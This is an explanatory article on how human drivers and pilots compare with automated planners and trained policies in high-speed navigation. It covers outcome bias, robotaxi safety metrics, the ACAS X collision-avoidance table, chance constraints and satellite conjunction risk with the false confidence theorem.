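# Human Judgement and Automated Control in High-Speed Navigation

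## What is being compared, and what counts as losing

High-speed navigation is the steering of a vehicle among obstacles or traffic at speeds that leave a few seconds or less for each decision. Trained people and computers both do it, and in many cars and aircraft they share the work. Engineers, psychologists and regulators disagree about whether a program that weighs probabilities or a practised driver or pilot should choose the next manoeuvre, and whether a person who watches the program adds any safety. As of December 2026, machines win many races on closed courses, and the operators of robotaxis (taxis with no driver aboard) report far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Yet automated vehicles still fail in some situations that most drivers handle easily, so whether people or machines do better depends a good deal on what counts as losing.

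In a well-known scene from the 1980 film *The Empire Strikes Back*, the pilot Han Solo is flying a freighter that can't jump to light speed because its hyperdrive is broken. Chased by a warship and four fighters, he turns into an asteroid field. The robot C-3PO calculates the odds against crossing one as approximately 3,720 to 1, and Solo answers, "Never tell me the odds!" He hides in a crater, and all four fighters that follow him are destroyed.

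Solo's escape does not show that the robot was wrong, because odds of 3,720 to 1 against mean one success in 3,721 attempts, and his may have been the one. In *Han Solo and Bayesian Priors*, an article in the statistics magazine Significance, Will Kurt invents a flight record that would produce the robot's figure, with 2 ships that got through and 7,440 that did not. Adding Solo's survival and the four lost fighters moves the estimate from 1 in 3,721 to about 1 in 2,480, a real change but too small to affect a sensible pilot's plans.

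Kurt makes a different objection, that the record covers all pilots and Solo is much better than most. He therefore starts from a belief of 20,000 to 1 in Solo's favour, combines it with the record, and gets a survival chance of roughly 75%. The method is sound, but the 20,000 is a guess about a film hero, and it outweighs the record of 7,442 flights only because Kurt made it that large. A real pilot who claims to be an exception needs a record of his or her own.

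The robot's advice also has a gap in it. C-3PO gives the chance of crossing the field and no figure for staying out of it. An odds-based decision is a choice made by weighting each possible outcome by its probability and its cost or value, and it needs those numbers for every option. For each action $a$, one adds up over the possible outcomes $o$

$$\text{expected cost}(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,C(o)$$

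and picks the action with the lowest total. If the pursuers would have destroyed the ship 9,999 times in 10,000 in open space, the asteroid field was the better bet even at the robot's odds.

### A good decision and a good result

The decision analyst Ward Edwards called every real decision a bet and held that one should judge it by the stakes and the odds, which people find hard to do. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short medical cases. In one, a physician performed a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated the decision itself, from −3 for incorrect and inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct. Their mean rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

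Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 people only one version. They found a larger gap, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and a gap remained even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

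Outcomes still carry information. As Baron and Hershey point out, a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. A run of similar decisions also reveals the probabilities. A thousand crossings of the asteroid field would establish the odds of surviving it, which Solo's single crossing could not. For the same reason, a single crash is weak evidence about an automated car compared with a crash rate over hundreds of millions of miles.

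### Calculation, training and intuition

An automated vehicle starts with state estimation, which means working out its position, speed and surroundings from imperfect sensors. A parked lorry may hide a pedestrian, and a laser scanner returns noisy distances. Systems differ in how they use the estimate. Many have a planner, which compares options while the vehicle is moving and chooses the next manoeuvre. Some planners assign probabilities to what other road users might do next.

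Other systems offer little to compare while they are moving. They run a policy, which is a rule, often a trained neural network, that maps the estimated situation directly to an action. Engineers commonly produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn as much reward as possible. The survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) describes drone policies that issue control commands without a separate planner. Such a drone may never compute a probability in flight. Chance was accounted for during training, when the policy was run in many different situations and the training procedure favoured whatever scored well on average.

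Judging plans by their average result is a choice that affects which plan is best. LaValle's textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory* contrasts two aims: finding the plan with the lowest average cost over many runs, even though nobody can predict a single run, and finding a plan that works whatever happens. Choosing the average-case plan means accepting that some runs will end badly. The worst-case plan may be very slow, and in heavy traffic the only such plan may be to stay parked.

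All of these methods are vulnerable to model error, a mismatch between the world and the assumptions a system computes or learns from. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on small racing drones flying through a series of gates. One controller followed a path that a computer had spent hours optimising for speed. Another re-optimised its flight continuously. Both treated a simple model of the drone as exact. The third was a policy trained on the same model. When the researchers made the simulated aerodynamics more realistic, the path follower's success rate fell from 44% to zero and the continuous optimiser's from 76% to 20%. The policy's stayed at 100%, and it succeeded 85% of the time on a physical drone. Song and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the goal each system was given. The policy was rewarded for progress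 through the gates and learned to leave itself a margin, whereas the path follower had to keep to a path that used all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections.

Expert intuition is fast judgement that comes from recognising patterns learned through practice with feedback. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's description of it as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Klein's earlier research on fire commanders found that they usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. This is closer to a policy than to a planner because most of the learning happened before the fire, though imagining the plan involves a little planning. Like a policy, intuition can also fail in situations unlike those it was learned from, as when firefighters with years of experience of ordinary fires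 enter a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding.

### What the person does, and how long there is to do it

"Keeping a human involved" can mean several different arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

| Role of the person | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Nobody is driving |
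| Approval ("human in the loop") | Confirms an action before the system takes it | The system waits |
| Supervision with a veto ("human on the loop") | Watches and can intervene | The system carries on |
| Remote assistance | Advises or confirms from a distance | The vehicle keeps control and must find its own safe course |
| None | Rides as a passenger, or is absent | The system carries on |

A vehicle can move between these arrangements during a journey. A takeover occurs when control passes from automation to a person, and UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, a research project on driverless trucks, includes such transitions among the things that operators should measure. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry safety standards concentrate on hazards that engineers have identified in advance, and that they carry over assumptions from vehicles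 with a human supervisor. Removing the supervisor removes someone who might notice a hazard the engineers had not identified.

Which roles are feasible depends on the time budget, the time between the first usable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which action still helps. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a stalled lorry comes into view 90 m ahead. Without braking, the car will reach it in 3 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road can take 7 m/s off the speed every second, so stopping takes 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 m. That leaves 26 m, or under 0.9 seconds, to notice the lorry, decide and begin to brake. A swerve can start later if the next lane is empty, and braking too late to stop still reduces the speed of impact.

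Nine-tenths of a second is too little time to ask a person for approval and use the answer. A remote adviser has even less time, because the picture has to reach them and their answer has to travel back. The same people might do well at decisions with a minute's notice, such as whether to enter a road that looks closed. Machines have delays too. Song and colleagues built a 40-millisecond delay into their simulations, during which their drone would fly 1.2 m at its top speed, also 108 km/h.

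### Four ways to lose

A driver, human or automated, can lose by being slower, by failing to finish, by causing more harm on average, or by failing badly in a rare case. The drone trials show that a faster controller can be less likely to finish. In the simple simulator, the path follower had the best average lap, 4.92 seconds against 5.14 for the trained policy, but it completed only 22 of its 50 runs, while the policy completed all 50. The path follower would be the better choice with unlimited attempts and a prize for the best single lap, but not with one drone and one race.

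Average harm is the usual measure on public roads. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and Widen discuss it as "positive risk balance", meaning that a computer driver should do no more harm than a human one. The result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In Pennsylvania the death rate per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest type of road and the most dangerous, so a fleet that kept to the safest roads could look several times better than the state average without driving any better. Differences in equipment can also skew the comparison. New cars with automatic emergency braking may do less harm than an ageing national fleet even if switching on the computer driver makes them slightly less safe.

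Deaths are also so rare that comparing death rates takes a long time. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one per 74 million miles. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet with no deaths at all would have to drive about 220 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its true rate was no higher than that. A software update can change the driving system before the fleet has covered that distance, a problem Koopman raises in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*.

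An automated system can cause less harm than human drivers on average but far more in a rare situation. In an invented example, human drivers in a region kill 100 people over a given distance, 98 in ordinary traffic and 2 at crash scenes where a police officer is waving cars around the wreckage. An automated fleet covers the same distance in the same conditions. It kills 20 people in ordinary traffic and, because the software misreads the officer's signals, 30 at crash scenes. The fleet halves total deaths to 50 but kills fifteen times as many people at crash scenes as the human drivers did.

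Judged by lives alone, the fleet should run, since keeping it off the road would mean 50 more deaths. This is a serious argument, and some writers would deploy for an improvement of only 10%. Koopman and Widen reply that the public is unlikely to accept a gain that shifts risk onto one group, or deaths that follow a pattern which a design change could have prevented at reasonable cost. That is a claim about what people will accept, and one could answer that people are wrong. But the breakdown matters even to someone who cares only about the total, because it shows that 30 of the 50 deaths have one cause. The operator can repair that fault, or meanwhile narrow the operating domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is allowed to work) to keep the cars away from crash scenes, and the toll then falls towards 20.

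Rare failures can also happen at the same time. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in an automated fleet may run the same software, so one defective update or a citywide power cut can cause hundreds of them to fail at once. A good average safety record from months without such an event is a poor guide to how the fleet will perform during one.

No one kind of evidence covers all four measures. Races give clear figures for speed and finishing, but on courses that the competitors know, and they show very little about harm to bystanders. Planning theory shows which choice would be best if the model were right, and research on expertise shows when a person's quick judgement can be trusted. Experiments on supervisors can isolate what the person watching adds. Service records can be used to estimate average harm only if the distance driven is known, and Scanlon, Kusano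 and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, note that public crash reports in the United States don't include it. Accident investigators can reconstruct what the system had sensed and computed before a crash, and so judge the decision apart from its result, but they cannot tell from one case how often similar crashes would happen. Design rules and regulations set out who is supposed to act, but they don't establish whether that person could have acted within the time budget.

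## How a planner turns probabilities into a manoeuvre

A planner repeats a short cycle while the vehicle is moving. In each cycle, the system reads its sensors, updates its estimate of the situation, predicts the possible outcomes of each available manoeuvre, scores those outcomes, and starts the manoeuvre with the best score. The vehicle usually carries out only the beginning of each plan, because a newer one soon replaces it.

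The steps can run at different rates. *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps* (Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues, 2020) describes a small race car that updated its map of obstacles about 3 times a second, planned a path 5 times a second and adjusted its steering and speed 50 times a second. Its depth camera had a range of 3 m. At up to 3 m/s the car reached its goal in all five trials, but at 4 m/s it did so only once in five, because its planned paths extended into space it had not yet seen. Adding a neural network that predicted the layout beyond the camera's range raised this to three in five, and to four after extra training in the same surroundings. Five trials are very few, but the improvement makes sense because at 4 m/s the car travels the camera's full range in three-quarters of a second.

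### From a sensor reading to a probability

No sensor reports the situation with certainty, so a probabilistic system keeps a list of possible situations with a probability for each. The technical name for this list is a belief. Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$ after the vehicle takes action $a$ and receives sensor reading $o$:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o\mid s')\sum_{s} P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum projects each earlier situation $s$ forward in time to give the probability of each new situation $s'$ before the reading arrives. The factor in front gives more weight to situations in which that reading was likely. The sign $\propto$ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to one.

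Suppose one stretch of road in 10,000 has an obstacle on it. A car's detector reports 90% of real obstacles and gives a false report on 2% of clear stretches. In a million stretches there are 100 obstacles, which produce 90 reports, and 999,900 clear stretches, which produce 19,998. After one report, the probability of an obstacle is 90 in 20,088, or about 0.45%. A second report on the same stretch raises it to about 17%, provided the detector's errors are independent from one report to the next.

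### The price of braking

Whether a 0.45% chance of an obstacle justifies braking depends on how bad a collision is compared with braking. Suppose the designer assigns a penalty of 1,000, in arbitrary units, to hitting the obstacle and a penalty of 1 to the delay and discomfort of braking, and assumes that braking always avoids the obstacle. If the probability of an obstacle is $p$, carrying on has an expected penalty of $1{,}000p$. The car should brake when this is more than 1, which happens when $p$ is above 0.1%. At 0.45%, the expected penalty for carrying on is 4.5, so the car brakes.

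If there is also a 2% chance that the car behind runs into the braking car, at a cost of 200, the expected cost of braking rises to $1 + 0.02 \times 200 = 5$, and the threshold rises to 0.5%. The sensors, the road and the 0.45% probability are unchanged, but the car now carries on because 0.45% is below the threshold.

Only the cost figures have changed. In the product $1{,}000p$, halving the cost of the collision has the same effect as halving its probability, so an error in either is equally serious. Engineers can check $p$ against recorded drives, but they can't use recordings to establish that hitting the obstacle is five times as bad as being hit from behind, so somebody has to decide that. The effectiveness of braking matters too. If the car is so close that braking would prevent only half of the collisions, the expected cost of braking is $5 + 500p$, and braking is worth it only when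 $p$ is above 1%.

The "optimal" choice in this example is the one with the lowest average cost over many such moments, assuming the probabilities and costs are right and the car must choose now. Often the car can wait. Suppose it can take one more reading and still have room to brake. There is a 2.4% chance of a second report, in which case it brakes at a cost of 5. Otherwise it carries on, and the obstacles the detector misses add 0.45 to the expected cost. The total is about 0.57, far below the 4.5 for carrying on regardless or the 5 for braking at once. To find this option, a planner has to consider what it will do after the next reading.

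### Planning several moves ahead

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the penalty for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If it matters that a lorry has been drifting towards the lane marking for ten seconds, the designer has to include the drift in the state.

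Dynamic programming solves the model by working backwards from the end. Let $J_k(s)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. With no steps left, a collision has its full cost and a safe pass has none. Each earlier step then follows from the one after it:

$$J_k(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big]$$

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that two aircraft on converging paths have more possible sequences of movements than the universe has particles. Dynamic programming accounts for all of them in about ten minutes on a desktop computer, because each calculation needs only the costs one step later.

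When sensors leave the state uncertain, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the planner chooses an action for each belief instead of each state. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg, 2022) uses a POMDP to steer a simulated vehicle through a crowd. The vehicle can measure where the pedestrians are but has to infer where each is heading. It receives a large reward for reaching its goal and a large penalty for moving too close to a person, with smaller penalties for slow driving, sudden braking and every step taken. A stationary vehicle incurs no penalty when a pedestrian comes close, because the designers assumed that avoiding the vehicle is then the pedestrian's responsibility, a judgement about blame that affects how the vehicle drives.

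POMDPs can rarely be solved exactly, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Practical systems use approximations instead, and the one used in aircraft collision avoidance has been tested unusually thoroughly.

### A complete case: ACAS X

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains its rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the paths pass too close to each other, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then picks the gentlest climb or descent instruction that still leaves enough space. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of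 collision about 8-fold when one aircraft has it, and 62-fold when both have it and their pilots respond.

But the rules are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update with a few changes took nearly six years. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore funded a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which replaces most of the rules with a table of expected costs. ACAS X and the system it succeeds are both now international standards.

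Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, set out the prototype in full. Five variables describe an encounter:

- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own, in steps of 100 ft (21 values)
- one's own rate of climb or descent, in steps of 250 ft per minute (21 values)
- the other aircraft's rate of climb or descent (21 values)
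- the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, from 0 to 40 seconds (41 values)
- the instruction now on display and the time until the pilot acts on it (23 values)

Multiplying these together gives 8.7 million states. The model assumes that both aircraft speed up or slow down vertically at random, except while a pilot is following an instruction. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The penalty is 0.01 for issuing an alert, 0.009 for strengthening it, and another 0.01 for reversing its direction. Each second without an alert brings a reward of 0.0001. The designers were therefore willing to accept up to about a hundred alerts to prevent one near collision. They describe the figures as "somewhat arbitrarily" chosen.

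Dynamic programming fills the table in under a minute, before any flight, and the table takes up 263 megabytes. In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. In one simulated head-on encounter, the expected penalty was 0.012 for a descend advisory, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb advisory. The system issued the descend advisory and strengthened it eight seconds later, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart. In the same encounter, TCAS issued a climb advisory and reversed it to a descent ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart.

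Some of the behaviour in the table surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude and still some way apart, the new logic delays its alert. The other aircraft may soon drift above or below, and an early instruction might need reversing. Waiting provides more information, as the second reading did for the car. The simplest version also issues no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision. Its model assumes the pilot needs five seconds to respond, so an alert would add a penalty with no benefit. Later versions assume the pilot may respond sooner, so they keep alerting for longer.

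The table assumes that the state is certain, which it never is. In the simulations, the error in the direction of the other aircraft had a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The system therefore keeps a belief $b$, looks up the costs $J(s,a)$ for each possible state, and weights them by probability:

$$\text{chosen action}=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,J(s,a)$$

This is safer than acting on the single most likely state, which would ignore a 40% chance of danger if safety were 60% likely. But the method, known as QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. In the braking example, it would put the expected loss from taking another look at 0.02 instead of 0.57, because it treats the next reading as infallible. It therefore gives no extra value to actions that improve the view, such as edging forward at a blind junction. This matters less in the air, where climbing or descending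 hardly changes what the sensors can detect.

### How it compared with TCAS

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran the prototype and TCAS through the same simulated encounters. The figures below are per million encounters.

| Simulated encounters | Near collisions, prototype | Near collisions, TCAS | Encounters with an alert, prototype | Encounters with an alert, TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, perfect sensors | 3 | 169 | 690,406 | 994,317 |
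| Based on US radar records, noisy sensors | 70 | 143 | 201,000 | 503,000 |

The head-on test overstates the prototype's advantage because its encounters came from the same model of random movement that the designers used to compute the table. In the second test, which used a model built from nine months of radar records, the advantage in near collisions fell from more than fiftyfold to about twofold. That is still a large gain, especially since the prototype issued fewer than half as many alerts.

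Two versions of the logic differed only in the penalty for an alert. Both minimised the worst expected penalty across three assumptions about how erratically aircraft fly, so each was optimal for the penalties it was given. Raising the penalty for an alert from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the share of encounters with an alert from 96% to 83%, but increased near collisions about tenfold, from 295 to 2,900 per million encounters. In the same test, TCAS alerted in 93% of encounters and had 11,300 near collisions per million.

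Holland and colleagues then spent fifteen months adjusting the penalties. Their first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS, including ten times in 21 seconds in one encounter. They raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. To discourage needless climbs and descents, they also added a penalty that grew with the change the pilot would have to make. After nine rounds of adjustment, near collisions with ACAS X were 1.48% of the number expected with no system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts than TCAS but strengthened them 6% more often.

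An earlier version did worse than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, a common situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that it issued 38% more alerts, because the model used to compute the table did not include such approaches. All these comparisons come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which designed the new logic and had also helped to develop TCAS. They are simulations that assume how pilots will respond, and real pilots don't always follow the instructions.

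ACAS X is "optimal" in the sense that it minimises the expected sum of the chosen penalties within a simplified model of flight. Being optimal in this sense does not determine whether the penalty for an alert should be 0.01 or 0.1.

### Limiting the risk instead of pricing it

Some designers prefer not to put a price on a crash and set a limit on its probability. A rule of this kind is a chance constraint:

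$$\min_a\ \mathbb{E}[C\mid a]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{collision}\mid a)\le\delta$$

The planner discards every manoeuvre with a modelled collision risk above $\delta$ and treats the rest as safe enough. From these it selects the "optimal" manoeuvre, meaning the one that minimises an objective function, which may include only time, fuel or comfort.

Suppose the chance of an obstacle is 0.3%. With the rear-end risk included, the expected cost is 3 for carrying on and 5 for braking, so a planner that minimises expected cost carries on. A 0.1% limit on the chance of hitting the obstacle would make it brake. But if that limit applies to every kind of crash, the 2% risk of being hit from behind rules out braking too, and the planner has no permitted manoeuvre.

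A looser limit can cause a different problem by ruling out the better manoeuvre. If the limit is 1% for any crash and the chance of an obstacle is 0.8%, carrying on meets the limit and braking does not, even though carrying on has an expected loss of 8 and braking only 5. This happens because the same limit applies to both crashes, although hitting the obstacle is five times as bad as the crash that braking might cause. The period the limit covers also matters. A vehicle with an independent 0.1% risk of crashing each second would have a 97% chance of crashing within an hour.

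In practice the two approaches can produce the same result. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos plotted safety against the alert rate for many alert penalties. With such a curve, a regulator can first set the level of safety and then choose the penalty that achieves it with the fewest alerts.

A stricter rule leaves probability out of the safety limit. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2018), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, tested one on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with another car beside it. For safety, the other car was virtual, and a person drove it with a joystick. A probabilistic planner chose a path about three times a second. Beneath it, a controller running 100 times a second kept an escape route open whatever the other driver did, including trying to crash. The researchers had computed the dangerous positions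 beforehand, which took about 16 hours. When the virtual car swerved blindly towards the test car, the controller moved the test car aside only as far as necessary, while a simpler design that switched to full avoidance sent it well outside its lane.

"Optimal" here means staying as close as possible to the planned path while keeping an escape available. The guarantee assumes that the other car can't turn or brake harder than the model allows. The guarantee is also approximate in the real controller, because the software simplifies the equations to solve them in time.

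### Sampling futures, and learning from them

A lookup table works well for five variables, but each extra variable multiplies its size, and planning for a car in traffic may involve dozens. Even for aircraft, adding horizontal movement directly would have required a table of more than a terabyte. The designers got it down to 500 megabytes only by solving the horizontal and vertical parts separately.

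Many vehicles calculate as they go instead. In predictive control, the computer plans the next few seconds, carries out the first fraction of the plan, and then plans again from the new position. The sampling-based version generates perhaps a thousand random sequences of steering and braking, simulates each one, and adds up its cost $S_i$. A common method then blends the sequences $u_i$, giving the cheap ones much more weight:

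$$u=\frac{\sum_i e^{-S_i/\lambda}\,u_i}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/\lambda}}$$

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly all the weight to the best-scoring sequence, and a larger one spreads the weight more evenly. This can be dangerous, since the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right is a straight line into the obstacle. The result is at best a good plan among those the computer tried, over the few seconds it looked ahead.

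A planner can also sample what other people might do. Gupta and colleagues used a planner that draws a set of possible futures, in which the pedestrians have different destinations, and searches for the actions that score best on average across them. The vehicle got through dense crowds more efficiently, and no less safely for the pedestrians, when this planner chose both speed and direction than when it chose only the speed along a fixed path.

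Sampling can miss rare dangers. If an obstacle has a 0.5% chance of being present and the planner samples 100 possible futures, the chance that none of them includes the obstacle is 61%. Carrying on then appears to be free of any risk from the obstacle. Sampling 1,000 futures cuts the chance of missing it to under 1%, but requires ten times as much computing in the same amount of time.

Reinforcement learning moves this work into training. In one standard method, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each simulated step, which costs $c$ and leads to state $s'$, it makes a small correction of size $\alpha$:

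$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[c+\min_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

This is the dynamic programming equation with one simulated outcome in place of the sum over all outcomes. The designers therefore need a simulator to produce outcomes, but they don't have to specify the probability of each. With a neural network in place of a table, the method can handle many more variables. Katz and colleagues, most of whom have worked on ACAS X, warn that for aircraft collision avoidance such methods are "often brittle" and need careful tuning to be safe.

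A trained policy is "optimal" only in the sense that it earned the highest average reward that training could find in the simulated situations. Usually nobody can prove that no better policy exists. The policy still depends on probabilities, which are set by how often each hazard appeared in the simulator. If the designers put an obstacle in 5% of the runs to give the program enough practice, and the true figure is 0.3%, the policy will learn to brake in cases where carrying on would be better. Correcting the penalty for a rear-end crash also takes more work, because a trained policy has to be retrained in the simulator, while a planner that calculates on the road needs only one new number and a table like the one in ACAS X needs a few minutes of recomputation.

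## Where the probability calculation goes wrong

A planner can do this arithmetic correctly and still choose badly. Poor data can make a collision look unlikely. A forecast can leave out how people will react to the vehicle, the model can omit the event that happens, and the planner can find a good answer too late to use it. Engineers have ways to address each of these failures, but most have drawbacks. A person in charge would avoid only some of these failures.

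### Poor data that make a satellite look safe

When a satellite approaches another satellite or a piece of debris, its operators usually have days to decide whether to move it. They use tracking data to estimate the miss distance and its uncertainty, then compute the probability of a collision. Many move the satellite if the probability is above 1 in 10,000.

Suppose the best estimate is a direct hit, with a miss distance of zero. Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects and $s$ the standard deviation of the position error, equal in both directions across the line of approach. The probability of collision is

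$$P = 1-e^{-R^2/(2s^2)}$$

With $R$ = 10 m, this gives about 39% when $s$ is 10 m, 0.5% when $s$ is 100 m, and 0.005% when $s$ is 1 km. The best estimate is still a direct hit, but worse tracking has lowered the probability below the threshold for action.

Engineers call this probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) explains how it happens. The positions that would result in a collision fill a disc of fixed size. As the uncertainty grows, the probability spreads over a wider area, so less of it falls inside the disc.

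If the estimated miss distance is larger than the combined radius, the probability first rises and then falls as the uncertainty grows. For an estimated miss of 200 m, it is about 7 in a million when $s$ is 50 m, 9 in 10,000 when $s$ is 141 m, and 5 in 100,000 when $s$ is 1 km. Operators normally see this sequence in reverse, because the uncertainty shrinks as tracking improves. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose probability of hitting Earth rose with further observations and then fell. The probability doesn't always fall before closest approach. When NASA's TIMED satellite, which cannot manoeuvre, passed close to the dead satellite Cosmos 2221, the probability kept rising until closest approach, although the two did not collide.

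How often would the threshold fail to flag a real collision? Suppose two objects really are heading for a direct hit. Tracking errors make the estimated miss distance $D$ vary, and the chance that it exceeds a distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}$. When $s$ is much larger than $R$, the computed probability is roughly $P_{\max}e^{-D^2/(2s^2)}$, where $P_{\max}$ is its value for an estimated direct hit. The chance that it falls below a threshold $t$ is therefore about $t/P_{\max}$, or 100% if $t$ is larger than $P_{\max}$. For a combined radius of 10 m:

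| Position uncertainty $s$ | Highest probability the formula can give | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 threshold misses a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | under 0.01% |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 2% |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 8% |
| 500 m | 0.02% | 50% |
| 1 km | 0.005% | 100% |

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit with an uncertainty of 100 m, and 2% of them fell below the threshold. An operator who took the threshold to mean one missed collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200. Balch and colleagues say that uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal.

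### The false confidence theorem and its critics

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a basic rule of probability. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever a calculation does not assign to "collision" it assigns to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either. Their false confidence theorem generalises this. Let $\theta$ be the true value of some quantity, $x$ the data, and $\text{Bel}_x(A)$ the probability that a method gives to claim $A$ after seeing the data. Assume that the method spreads its probability smoothly, with no lump on any single value. Then for any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1 there is a false claim $A$ for which

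$$\Pr\big(\text{Bel}_x(A)\ge 1-\alpha\big)\ \ge\ p$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $p$ = 0.99, for example, some false claim will receive at least 99% confidence at least 99% of the time. The proof uses a tiny region around the true value. The claim that the true value lies outside this region is false, but the region is so small that nearly all the probability falls outside it.

Such a claim looks contrived, and *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) concedes that some of the affected claims are trivial. But satellite operators ask a question of this form. "The objects will miss" means that their true separation lies outside a small disc, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) shows that claims of roughly this form are vulnerable to false confidence in general. Another objection is to the theorem's assumption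 of smoothness. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) notes that the theorem does not cover a distribution with a lump of probability on one value, and offers such a distribution for the satellite problem.

A more practical objection is that an operator needs to know how likely a given encounter is to end in a collision, whereas the table shows how often the threshold misses a direct hit. With an uncertainty of 500 m, the threshold misses half of all direct hits. Yet of all the encounters with that uncertainty and an estimated miss distance of zero, only about 1 in 5,000 would end in a collision, provided that all true positions were about equally likely beforehand. An expected-cost calculation requires the second figure. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, compares the situation to two cars somewhere in a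 large car park, which are probably not side by side even though nobody has looked.

This seems right but incomplete. A low probability can be a good reason not to manoeuvre, even when the data are poor, but it is a bad reason to stop tracking, because one more measurement could easily change the estimate. A planner that compares only "move" and "stay" leaves out the option of measuring again, as the car in the braking example did until its options included a second reading.

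### What satellite operators do about it

Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with 99.9% confidence, and moving the satellite whenever the two regions overlap. If the error estimates are right, this caps the long-run collision rate at 0.227% of encounters. Poor data enlarge the regions, which leads to more manoeuvres.

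Hejduk and colleagues, who worked for NASA's collision-avoidance programme, tested a similar rule at 95% confidence on about 11,000 past encounters involving twelve NASA satellites. Two days before closest approach, the ordinary threshold would have required 48 manoeuvres and the overlap rule 364. A compromise called maximum probability, which shrinks the uncertainty in the calculation until the probability peaks and uses the peak value, would have required 95.

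Each manoeuvre interrupts the satellite's work and risks a fault such as a stuck thruster, so a sevenfold increase is a strong objection to the overlap rule. Hejduk and colleagues also argue that operators already face far more danger than they can avoid, since about 95% of the debris large enough to end a mission is too small to track. This is less convincing, because being unable to avoid untracked debris doesn't make it sensible to ignore a tracked object that would be easy to avoid.

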